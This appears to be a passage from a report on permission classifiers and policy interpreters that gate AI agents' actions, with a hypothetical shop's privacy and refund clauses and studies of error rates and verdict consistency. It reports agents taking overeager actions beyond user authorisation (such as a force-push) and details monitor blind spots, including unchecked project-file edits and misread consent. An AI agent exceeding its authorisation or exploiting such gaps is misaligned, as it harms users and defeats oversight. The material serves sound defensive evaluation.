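In the launch version, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results because they may contain planted instructions. When its engineers included both, the classifier performed worse on overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A drawback of the chosen design is that if the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

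When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns the decisions to the user, or stops if no user is present. It also denies an action when the classifier fails to return a usable answer.

### What the first error rates mean

Anthropic published three sets of results for the launch version. They come from 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, 52 real "overeager" actions (in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised), and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

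| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False negatives, overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| False negatives, artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", represents only about nine actions in a small sample, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, and the classifier may do better or worse on dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

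How these rates work out in practice depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 actions are dangerous. Then

dangerous actions let through = 100 × 0.17 = 17

harmless actions blocked = 99,900 × 0.004 ≈ 400.

The classifier blocks about 483 actions, and 83 of them, or roughly one in six, are dangerous. If only 10 actions in 100,000 were dangerous, about one block in fifty would be correct. Reviewers would mostly see false alarms and might start overruling blocks out of habit, just as users approved requests before.

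By the same calculation, the first stage alone would let through only about 7 of the 100 dangerous actions, but it would block about 8,500 harmless ones. Adding the second stage lets through ten more dangerous actions and prevents about 8,100 of those false blocks. That is probably worthwhile for a programming agent, which usually finds another way after a false block. It might not be worthwhile for clause 3, because a wrong disclosure can't be undone.

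In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the classifier took this to cover a force-push. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier took that approval to cover later ones. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt but found no version that gained more than it lost. The shop would face the same problem if Ana wrote "please sort it out with the repair firm" and the agent sent the firm her whole order history, which she had not agreed to share.

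Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode for this weakness. They wrote 128 requests such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" and surrounded the right target with similar ones that belonged to other people or other tickets. The agent attempted 253 changes, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe ones, partly because the agent made 93 of the changes by editing project files, which the classifier never checks. Among the actions it did check, the classifier still let through 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues say these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they made every request ambiguous on purpose. The rates are a better guide than the 17% to how an interpreter might do on the shop's hard cases, though Anthropic has changed the classifier since.

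The classifier also treats the user as the person with authority. That is reasonable for a developer working on their own code, but the shop's user is a customer. In a comparison of agent defences, *Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every tested call when the instruction came in the user's message. A shop that adapted this design would have to tell the interpreter that Ana can authorise only the use of her own data.

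### Comparing the classifier with people

A 17% miss rate could still be an improvement if people miss more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment on this. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to do programming work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which they never ran.

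Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, testers refused 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Neither stopped the other 110. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that a model judges better than a person who is paying attention. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, in a setting where mistakes had no consequences for them. Fatigue can't fully explain their misses, since they caught only about one command in six at the start. The experiment also used clearly dangerous commands, while the classifier is weakest when consent is ambiguous. The comparison counts only the dangers each side missed, so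 a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The result therefore has to be read alongside the false-positive rate, which Anthropic measured on different data.

Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He asks for more independent confirmation, particularly on planted instructions.

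Anthropic's data from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, other differences between the two groups could explain some of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

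By August, users were approving 97% of the requests to run single actions. They rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Plans probably need correcting more often than single commands do, but the difference suggests that people consider a request carefully when it is worth their time.

### Knowing what a call will do

A model can read a command correctly and still fail to predict its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that cleans up and rebuilds a project. The details are in a separate file that the command calls, so the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

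Researchers compared several automatic approvers in October 2026. On 682 programming tasks with a hidden danger, 14.8% ended in harm with Anthropic's auto mode, compared with 19.7% when an agent ran without an approval step. The difference is small, and the two figures come from different agent software. The researchers also replaced auto mode's usual classifier model with one from OpenAI, so the results are better evidence about the design than about the product Anthropic ships.

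Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then gives the interpreter a short report of what changed. With this report, 6.7% of the tasks ended in harm. A second test used pairs of tasks that were identical except that the tool in one of them secretly damaged a file. The interpreter blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions without the report and 1.0% with it. The report therefore reduced both harm and unnecessary blocking, whereas stricter judgement would have reduced harm only by blocking more harmless tasks.

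A refund is easier to check because the tool pays the amount given in the call. But a call such as book_repair(order 17) may send the repair firm a customer's name, address and phone number without listing any of them. The interpreter can't apply clause 3 to data it isn't given, so the enforcement point should first work out what message the call will send, then give the interpreter the message's recipient and fields.

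### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, runs inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, in which a second agent decides whether an action may go outside those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 agent actions within the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

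The sandbox therefore handles most actions, and the model considers only about 7% of all actions. The reviewer also gets more material than Anthropic's classifier did at launch. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, it normally receives relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can look up missing facts. OpenAI's reviewer can therefore check where a job number came from, but it is more exposed to text that someone has planted.

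A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer considers the approval but can deny the action again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. This suits the shop better than treating the user's approval as final.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved and caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. If users approve nearly everything, the first figure is weak evidence that the approvals were right. The second isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because Anthropic tested real overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues describe the approach as giving up determinism for expressivity, and they don't expect it to provide guarantees.

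### Interpreters for a company's own policy

The policies that come with these programming tools mostly concern damage and leaks. Customer-service policies have more steps and conditions, and there is less evidence about them.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) uses a model to extract requirements from a company's design documents and arrange them in a tree that links each one to its source. A second step turns the tree into prompts with examples, which a model uses to classify an application's inputs and outputs. GPT-4o classified 70% to 73% of inputs correctly in tests with 100 inputs for each of two applications. The extraction step did worse. The best model found 53.3% of the requirements that security engineers had identified for one application and 19.4% for the other, so requirements were lost even though the policy stayed in English.

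Newer models do better on some tests. *AdaGuard* (2026) trained a small model to apply policies of 1 to 100 user-written rules. The model was right 89.3% of the time on one benchmark and 71.8% on another, a gap large enough to make its performance on a new policy hard to predict.

PolicyGuard is closest to what the shop needs. Before each call that would change something, a separate model reads the policy and the conversation, marks each requirement as met or not met, and then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it tells the agent what is missing, such as the customer's confirmation. *PolicyGuard* measured the share of 50 airline tasks that an agent completed correctly in all four attempts:

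| Agent's model | No check | Compiled Python checks | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The compiled checks, built with Zwerdling and colleagues' method, often blocked legitimate changes because they couldn't read the conversation. The advantage over having no check was smaller on the retail and telecom tasks, at about one percentage point. A separate verifier also did better than the agent did when checking its own call against the same policy and checklist (58% versus 50% with GPT 5.4), but the difference was only four tasks.

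When the verifier received only the original policy, each agent gained just two points over having no check. The gains were larger when it also received a checklist for each tool, which a model had prepared in advance from the policy. That increase isn't statistically established, but it fits Google's advice that interpreters do better with specific requirements. When the experimenters kept the checklist and removed the policy, the verifier blocked more legitimate calls because it could no longer tell which items didn't apply. The shop should therefore give the verifier both the policy and the checklist.

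### Ordering programs, models and people

Anthropic and OpenAI both put fixed limits first, a model second and a person last. OpenAI does the same for its own network access. In OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, a managed policy allows expected destinations, blocks known bad ones and requires approval only for unfamiliar ones. The shop can use the same order:

1. A program applies every denial that must always hold. It blocks calls on another customer's order, any disclosure of card numbers or passwords, and any payment that takes an order above $100 without an entry in the approval register. Nothing later in the sequence can reverse these.
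2. A program allows the routine cases, such as a $60 refund on Ana's own order, or giving the assigned courier her name, address and phone number.
3. A model considers what is left, which is mainly the five other disclosures a day under clause 3.
4. A person decides the cases that the model refers, and all refunds above the limit.

The second step needs care because the model doesn't check actions that a program has already allowed. Anthropic warns that even a narrow allow rule can let a destructive argument through. The courier rule should therefore specify the courier, the order and the three fields rather than allow every use of the tool that contacts couriers. According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer's exception can also override an organisation's soft block, so a limit that must apply to everyone belongs in the first step, outside the model's prompt.

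Clause 2 needs no model at all, so a persuasive message from someone who claims to be Ana's daughter makes no difference.

Clause 1 needs a program and a manager. If 12 of the day's 300 refunds exceed the limit, the manager has few enough requests to read each one properly. Each request should show the order, the amount, the earlier refunds and the reason, so that the manager judges the refund instead of just clicking "allow". To check that this works, the shop can use the August experiment's method and occasionally include an invented refund that the manager ought to refuse.

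A model could still help with refunds by checking that the customer asked for one. It should be able to stop a refund that the program has allowed, but not release one that the program has blocked. If Anthropic's 0.4% rate applied here, which nobody has shown, the model would wrongly stop about one of the 300 refunds each day. The agent could then ask the customer "Would you like me to refund this?" and try again.

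Under clause 3, the model should at first be able to deny a request or refer it to the privacy officer, but not allow it. It can deny requests that have no chance of approval. For the rest, it can collect the facts for the officer and record what it would have decided. If the five requests grew to 500, the model would have to allow some without the officer. The shop could start by letting it allow requests for the least sensitive data, such as a first name, and add other fields only where its recorded decisions had matched the officer's.

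## Measuring whether like cases get the same verdict

A program that evaluates clause 1 always gives the same verdict on the same facts, but the model that reads clause 3 might not. Suppose the model refuses to give Ana's phone number to the neighbour who has her parcel. Before relying on that verdict, the shop needs to know whether it would be the same on a second run, with different phrasing or with another company's model.

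### Four tests for one clause

Each test changes one thing about a case and compares the verdicts before and after.

| Test | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | Send the neighbour's request again |
| Reword | The wording of the case or the clause, but not its meaning | "The person next door" for "the neighbour" |
| Irrelevant facts | A fact that has no bearing on the clause | The grinder cost $60, not $140 |
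| Model | The interpreter | Send the same text to another company's model |

The verdict should stay the same in all four. But an interpreter that denies everything would pass them all, so the shop also needs edits that should change the verdict, such as adding a message in which Ana agrees to the call.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, use both kinds of edit on criminal cases. Their "should-not-change" edits alter the defendant's wealth, for example, or add an irrelevant expert opinion. Their "should-change" edits alter the amount stolen, or whether the act was intentional. If f(x) is the verdict on a case x, and x' is the edited case, the two scores are

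invariance = share of should-not-change edits where f(x') = f(x)

change alignment = share of should-change edits where f(x') ≠ f(x).

An interpreter that denies everything gets 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, change alignment. Change alignment counts any change as a success, so an interpreter that wrongly gives the neighbour Ana's number, and then wrongly refuses once Ana has agreed, gets full marks. The shop should therefore compare the second verdict with the privacy officer's answer. Chen and colleagues found that existing legal models were systematically sensitive to irrelevant changes.

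Someone has to decide which facts are irrelevant under each clause. The price of the grinder matters under clause 1 but not under clause 3. If sensible people would disagree about whether a fact is relevant, it is better to leave it out of the test.

Formal rules need testing too, but earlier, when a model translates the written policy into them. Cedar passes the repeat test automatically, but the model that drafted the Cedar policy may not. To test the model, an engineer can reword the clause, have the model translate it again, and compare the two drafts with a solver.

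### Why identical requests can get different verdicts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and the software around it normally picks one at random, favouring high scores. If "deny" has a 90% chance and "allow" 10%, about one run in ten will allow the request. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so repeated runs should match.

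In practice, like cases often get different verdicts. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions from real court cases, each with the facts and both sides' arguments, and asked models which side should win. At temperature zero, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 all sometimes named different winners when asked exactly the same question more than once.

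The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store these scores with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles several customers' requests in a batch, and the batch's size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. The neighbour's request could therefore get different verdicts depending on how busy the server is.

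Rounding differences are tiny, so they change the top token only when two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading scores were closest.

At a rate of 0.19% per token, an interpreter's 500-token explanation would have a 61% chance of containing at least one change if the tokens were independent (1 − 0.9981^500 ≈ 0.61). In practice, each token depends on the ones before it, so a single change can alter the rest of the argument. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a model solve maths problems, 53.8% of its answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes, though many of them may still have reached the same conclusion.

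*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed makes the sampling repeatable but doesn't affect the rounding. To remove both sources of variation, the server also has to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that does this. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts with the ordinary software and one with the lab's. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the lab's method at first reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%, and by about 34% after another team improved it. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a method that reduces throughput less, suggests that such losses may be why operators mostly reserve deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

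At five requests a day, a slower server would hardly matter. But a deterministic interpreter passes only the repeat test. It can still deny "the neighbour" every time and allow "the person next door" every time, because the case is still a close call, even though the software always gives the same verdict for the same wording.

Tests on a quiet server can also miss the problem, so the shop should test at the times of day when customers use the agent. The test texts should be of realistic length, because in one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiments, batching changed the scores at more than half of the steps when the text was 256 tokens long and at none when it was 512.

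### Putting numbers on agreement

If an interpreter denies a request with probability p, two runs agree when both deny or both allow:

agreement of two runs = p² + (1 − p)².

If an interpreter gives one of two possible verdicts on a request with probability p = 0.9, two independent runs agree with probability 0.9^2 + 0.1^2, or 82%. All five of five runs agree with probability 0.9^5 + 0.1^5, or 59%, so five identical requests get mixed verdicts about 41% of the time.

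Where the right answer is known, a related measure is pass^k, the chance that all k trials succeed. For one case with success rate p it equals p^k, and a test reports the average over its cases. (The share of airline tasks that agents completed in all four attempts, which *PolicyGuard* reports, is pass^4.) To estimate it from n trials with c successes, count the possible groups of k trials and find the share that contains only successes:

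pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With nine successes in ten trials, pass^4 is 126/210, or 60%.

Two interpreters with the same average accuracy can differ widely in pass^k. Suppose one always gets nine of ten cases right and always gets the tenth wrong, while the other has a 90% chance of being right each time it judges a case. Both are 90% accurate, but pass^4 is 90% for the first and 66% for the second. The first is also easier to repair, because all its mistakes are on the same case.

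For a panel of several interpreters, researchers often use entropy, which measures how evenly the verdicts divide. If a share p of the panel denies the request,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 0 bits when everyone agrees and 1 bit when the panel splits evenly. Among five interpreters, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 bits and a 3–2 split gives 0.97.

A handful of matching runs is weak evidence that an interpreter is consistent. If it had a 26% chance of giving the other verdict on each run, ten runs would still all match about one time in twenty. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 1%, the shop needs about 300 matching runs. At 2 cents each, that costs $6 a case. The shop can afford this for a few important cases, but most of the budget is better spent on testing rewordings.

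### Rewording a question about a contract

Some American judges have asked chatbots what ordinary people understand by a word in a contract or statute, and legal scholars have since tested whether the answers depend on how the question is phrased. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, used 138 short insurance disputes in which a model had to decide whether a policy covered a loss. They phrased the question in nine ways, for example by changing "yes or no" to "no or yes", asking whether the model agreed with a statement, or offering options A and B.

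Each of 15 models judged nine versions of each of the 138 disputes, which makes 2,070 pairs of model and dispute. The model gave the same answer to all nine versions in only 9 of those pairs. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, did so for 5 disputes and gave the same answer to eight of the nine versions for another 63.

The test is harsh in places, with one version asking whether the model disagrees that John is "not covered", which would confuse many people. But even without the four versions that caused the most trouble, only 33% of the combinations were unanimous. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone rephrases a question until they get the answer they want. The shop's customers could do the same with the interpreter, intentionally or not.

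Purushothama and colleagues also describe two related studies. In one, Jonathan Choi had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found several models considerably sensitive to the wording. In the other, Brandon Waldon and colleagues reversed models' answers with small edits chosen to do so. Most of the 15 models had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, so they are a poor guide to the models a shop would use in 2026. In a follow-up, Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 was fairly robust to rephrasing when it reasoned before answering, though its answers still didn't track people's answers well. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that the leading commercial models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones, but still sometimes give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question.

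### Five models and 56 rules

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, ran the model test on clauses far vaguer than the shop's. They took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 to guide its Claude models, and reworded each as a rule for a chatbot's reply. Five open-weight models (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama) then read real conversations and judged whether the reply complied, answering yes or no without explanation or random sampling. To limit computation, the team tested all 56 rules on 1,000 of the 5,000 conversations in the test set, and only the five most disputed rules on the full set.

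For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of these, the share was over 85%. One requires the reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The other requires the reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

Under the equality rule, the five models disagreed in 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81 bits. Five yes-or-no answers can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so these figures imply that about 53% of the conversations split 3–2, 41% split 4–1 and 6% were unanimous. Five tossed coins would be unanimous 6% of the time and average 0.83 bits. The models weren't answering at random, but one model's verdict under this rule is of very little use in predicting the others'.

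The verdicts probably differ partly because the rule often has nothing to do with the conversation. If someone asks for a soup recipe, the reply won't mention equality. One model may conclude that the reply fails to recognise the right to equality, and another that it contains nothing objectionable. He and colleagues observe that systems of this kind don't first check whether a rule applies. The shop can avoid this problem by letting its interpreter answer "clause 3 does not apply", much as XACML has a separate NotApplicable result.

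### Prescribing a method of interpretation

Courts face the same problem and limit it partly through canons of interpretation, maxims about how to read a legal text. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) includes canons among the legal methods that could guide AI systems when the rules don't settle a case. He et al. tried this by adding to the prompt one of twelve reading instructions based on a handbook by Justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner.

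The "narrow" instruction tells the model to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, and the "broad" one to serve the rule's purpose. The other ten are more specific. Under "negative implication", a list excludes whatever it leaves out. Under "omitted case", the model treats anything the text doesn't cover as outside the rule. Under "surplus meaning", every word has to add something. The table gives the average entropy across the five models for the five most disputed rules:

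| Requirement on the reply | No canon | Best canon | Worst canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 (narrow) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) | 0.71 (omitted case, general terms) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 (omitted case) |
| Assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (broad, harmonisation) | 0.55 (negative implication) |
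| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonisation) | 0.57 (consistent usage) |

Harmonisation means reading the parts of a rule so that they don't conflict. A suitable canon removed between a quarter and a third of the entropy, which helps but leaves much disagreement. No canon was best for every rule; "negative implication" worked best for two and worst for a third. Some canons also created disagreement in cases where the models had agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only "surplus meaning" removed more disagreement than it added.

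A canon also changes the verdicts themselves. He and colleagues found that the broad and narrow instructions each reversed many of the models' original answers. Leaving the instruction out isn't neutral either, because all five models leaned towards broad readings by default. Under a narrow reading of "necessary" in clause 3, the interpreter might refuse the repair firm Ana's phone number because the driver can knock on her door, while under a broad reading it might allow the disclosure so that the driver doesn't make a wasted trip. The privacy officer should choose the reading that the shop wants and then measure how consistently the interpreter applies it. The canon with the lowest entropy may not give that reading, so entropy shouldn't be the basis for the choice.

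### Rewriting the clause

The second remedy is to change the text. He et al. had a small model propose new wordings and a larger one judge conversations under each wording, applying all twelve canons in turn. They considered a wording good if the verdict stayed the same whichever canon the judge applied. In one version, the small model wrote ten revisions in each round and the software kept the one with the lowest entropy. In another, they trained the small model, rewarding it mostly for agreement between verdicts and partly for staying close to the original wording.

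They applied this to five rules on which the canons had led to the most disagreement. The best revisions brought average entropy down sharply on the 5,000 conversations:

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation and property | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
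| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions replace a requirement with a prohibition. That settles the case of the soup recipe, since a reply that never mentions torture doesn't promote it. It also weakens the rule, because a reply that describes torture neutrally might now comply. For each of the five revisions, most of the seven people who checked it thought it hadn't substantially changed the meaning.

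Without that check, the method can produce a rule that is easy to apply consistently but no longer serves its original purpose. The version that selected only for the lowest entropy turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that every reply include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Agreeing on whether a reply contains a song is much easier than agreeing on whether it reduces risks to humanity. For the shop, the rule "share personal data only with recipients whose names begin with C" would also get excellent agreement.

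These results are also narrower than those for the canons, because a single model made all the judgements. They show that the new wordings make one model's verdict depend less on the canon, but they don't show that five different models would agree.

All the models in the study date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so a current interpreter may well do better. The GPT-5 result on insurance disputes suggests this too, though it concerns rephrasing rather than disagreement between models. The shop can use the study's method without relying on its numbers. It could write three versions of clause 3, run its own interpreters on the same fifty requests under each, and have the privacy officer reject any version that changes the clause's meaning.

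### How consistent people are

A model with a few inconsistencies might still be an improvement on the people it replaces. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in an invented war-crimes case that other researchers had already tested on 31 US federal judges. The versions varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, while the judges were influenced by sympathy. If sympathy is legally irrelevant, GPT-4o passed an irrelevant-facts test that the judges failed. The experiment covered only one case and one irrelevant fact, so it doesn't contradict the broader failures that Chen and colleagues found.

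According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described another experiment in an April 2026 lecture, in which judges and models had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models' decisions varied far less than the humans'.

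These findings fit with the unstable answers that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recorded. Choice-of-law questions have rules that settle the answer, whereas Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used hard questions with arguments on both sides, where a small disturbance is more likely to change the answer.

Comparing a hundred judges with a hundred runs of one model also compares disagreement among different interpreters with variation within a single one. Some of the gap would appear even if every judge were perfectly consistent. A fairer comparison would be between a panel of people and a panel of models, or between one judge's decisions on the same file a few months apart and repeated runs of one model.

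One of the insurance disputes gives a rough estimate of how often people agree on a hard case. Belinda, a sculptor, fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers water damage from "an internal source". Only 17% of the people who read the case thought the policy covered her. If all the others answered no, two people picked at random would agree 72% of the time. GPT-4's output strongly favored paying her.

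A model may also be consistent because it ignores half of the question. Katz and Zamir found that when models were told to follow the law, they largely disregarded justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the law, while humans balanced the two. Applying "reasonably necessary" also requires balance, since it means weighing Ana's privacy against her wish to have her parcel. An interpreter that refused every request not strictly required would be consistent, but it would be applying a different standard from the one in the clause.

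### When the clause itself is open

One objection to these measurements is that some disagreement is legitimate. In Hart's penumbra, two careful managers could decide the neighbour's request differently without either being wrong. He et al. accept that drafters sometimes leave a rule ambiguous for good reasons. On this view, pushing entropy to zero would force a single answer where clause 3 has none.

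The objection applies when reasonable interpreters disagree with each other, but not when a single interpreter is inconsistent. If the clause allows two answers, the shop may choose either, but it has no reason to give one neighbour the number and refuse the next because the server was busier. Running each of five models once cannot distinguish disagreement between models from inconsistency within one.

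Repeated runs can. Let the shop send each case to every interpreter many times and estimate each one's chance of denying it. The entropy of the pooled verdicts then divides into two parts:

pooled entropy = average entropy within each interpreter + disagreement between interpreters.

Suppose five interpreters give these results:

| Case | Chance of "deny" for each interpreter | Pooled entropy | Within | Between |
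|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour asks for Ana's number | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Insurer asks for her order history | 100%, 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |

Both cases produce 60% denials overall, but in the neighbour's case every interpreter is undecided and the verdict is mostly chance, while in the insurer's case each interpreter has a settled view and the views conflict. He and colleagues took a single answer from each model without random sampling, so a 51-to-49 lean was recorded the same way as a 99-to-1 lean. Their figures therefore don't show how much of the disagreement came from settled readings and how much from near-ties.

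The obvious remedy for noise is to run the interpreter five times and take the majority verdict. This works well when the noise is mild, raising a 90% chance of "deny" to 99%. But it raises a 60% chance only to 68%, so the neighbour's request should go to the privacy officer. The same analysis should cover rewording. If an interpreter denies "the neighbour" and allows "the person next door", the difference comes from the wording rather than from a reading of clause 3, even if each verdict is repeatable.

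In the insurer case, someone has to read the models' reasons. If two models allow the disclosure because they overlooked that the insurer asked about only one order, they have made a mistake and the clause is not at fault. If both sides give reasons that a sensible manager could accept, the clause does not settle the question, so the officer decides it and adds the answer to the policy.

### Agreement without accuracy

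Consistent interpreters can still be wrong. Purushothama and colleagues tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes. On the plainest version of the question, three of the models each gave the same answer to every dispute, which made them consistent but useless for judging coverage.

Adding more models helps less than it seems to. If five interpreters each got 20% of cases wrong independently, all five would be wrong together on only 0.03% of cases, but if they shared the same misreading, that figure could be as high as 20%. Models learn from overlapping text, and the panel in the constitution study included two versions of Qwen and two of Gemma, so their errors are probably not independent.

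The shop therefore needs some answers that don't come from a model. The privacy officer could decide fifty disclosures before seeing any of the interpreter's verdicts, and a second manager could decide the same fifty separately. If they agree on 42, those 42 can be used to test accuracy. Cases where the interpreters all agree with each other but contradict both managers deserve attention first, because none of the four consistency tests would have found them. The other eight have no agreed answer yet, so they can't count for or against the interpreter.

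## Checking that a clause keeps its meaning in a long policy

The shop's policy has three clauses, but within a year it could have forty, covering warranties, discounts, complaints and tone of voice. The interpreter that applies clause 3 may then receive all forty at once, and it may interpret clause 3 differently even though nobody has edited that clause.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. A parent asks a chatbot whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old. The chatbot replies that it generally is, suggests a dose, and says that in the parent's place it would probably try it. The researchers asked the model Claude Haiku 5.5 whether this reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice. The model found a breach when it read that rule alone, but found no breach of any rule when it read the same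 rule among 56 others.

### Six models and 57 rules

Liao and colleagues reduced OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, to 57 one-line rules such as "Protect people's privacy" and "Be warm". Six models then judged 500 conversations, each consisting of a user's request and a chatbot's reply. For each rule, the models judged whether the reply broke it and could answer yes, no or unsure. Answers vary between runs, so the researchers asked every question five times.

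Each judge checked every conversation against the rules in two ways. In separate calls, it received and judged one rule at a time. In a full call, it received all 57 rules and gave a verdict on each, then on the whole set.

Each judge found breaches at significantly different rates in the two kinds of call for between 37 and 45 of the 57 rules (64.9% to 78.9%). In nearly all these cases, the judge was more lenient in the full call. Many of the largest differences were on low-stakes style rules, such as "Be concise and conversational", but all six judges were also more lenient about a rule that forbids a model to pursue objectives nobody gave it.

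Liao and colleagues also compared the verdicts on the whole set. If breaking any one rule breaks the policy, the overall verdict should match the worst verdict on any single rule. With yes scored as 1, unsure as ½ and no as 0, a judge is inconsistent on a conversation s when

Y(C, s) ≠ max [Y(c₁, s), Y(c₂, s), ..., Y(c₅₇, s)],

where Y(C, s) is the verdict on the whole set and Y(c₁, s) is the verdict on rule 1. In the melatonin case, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.

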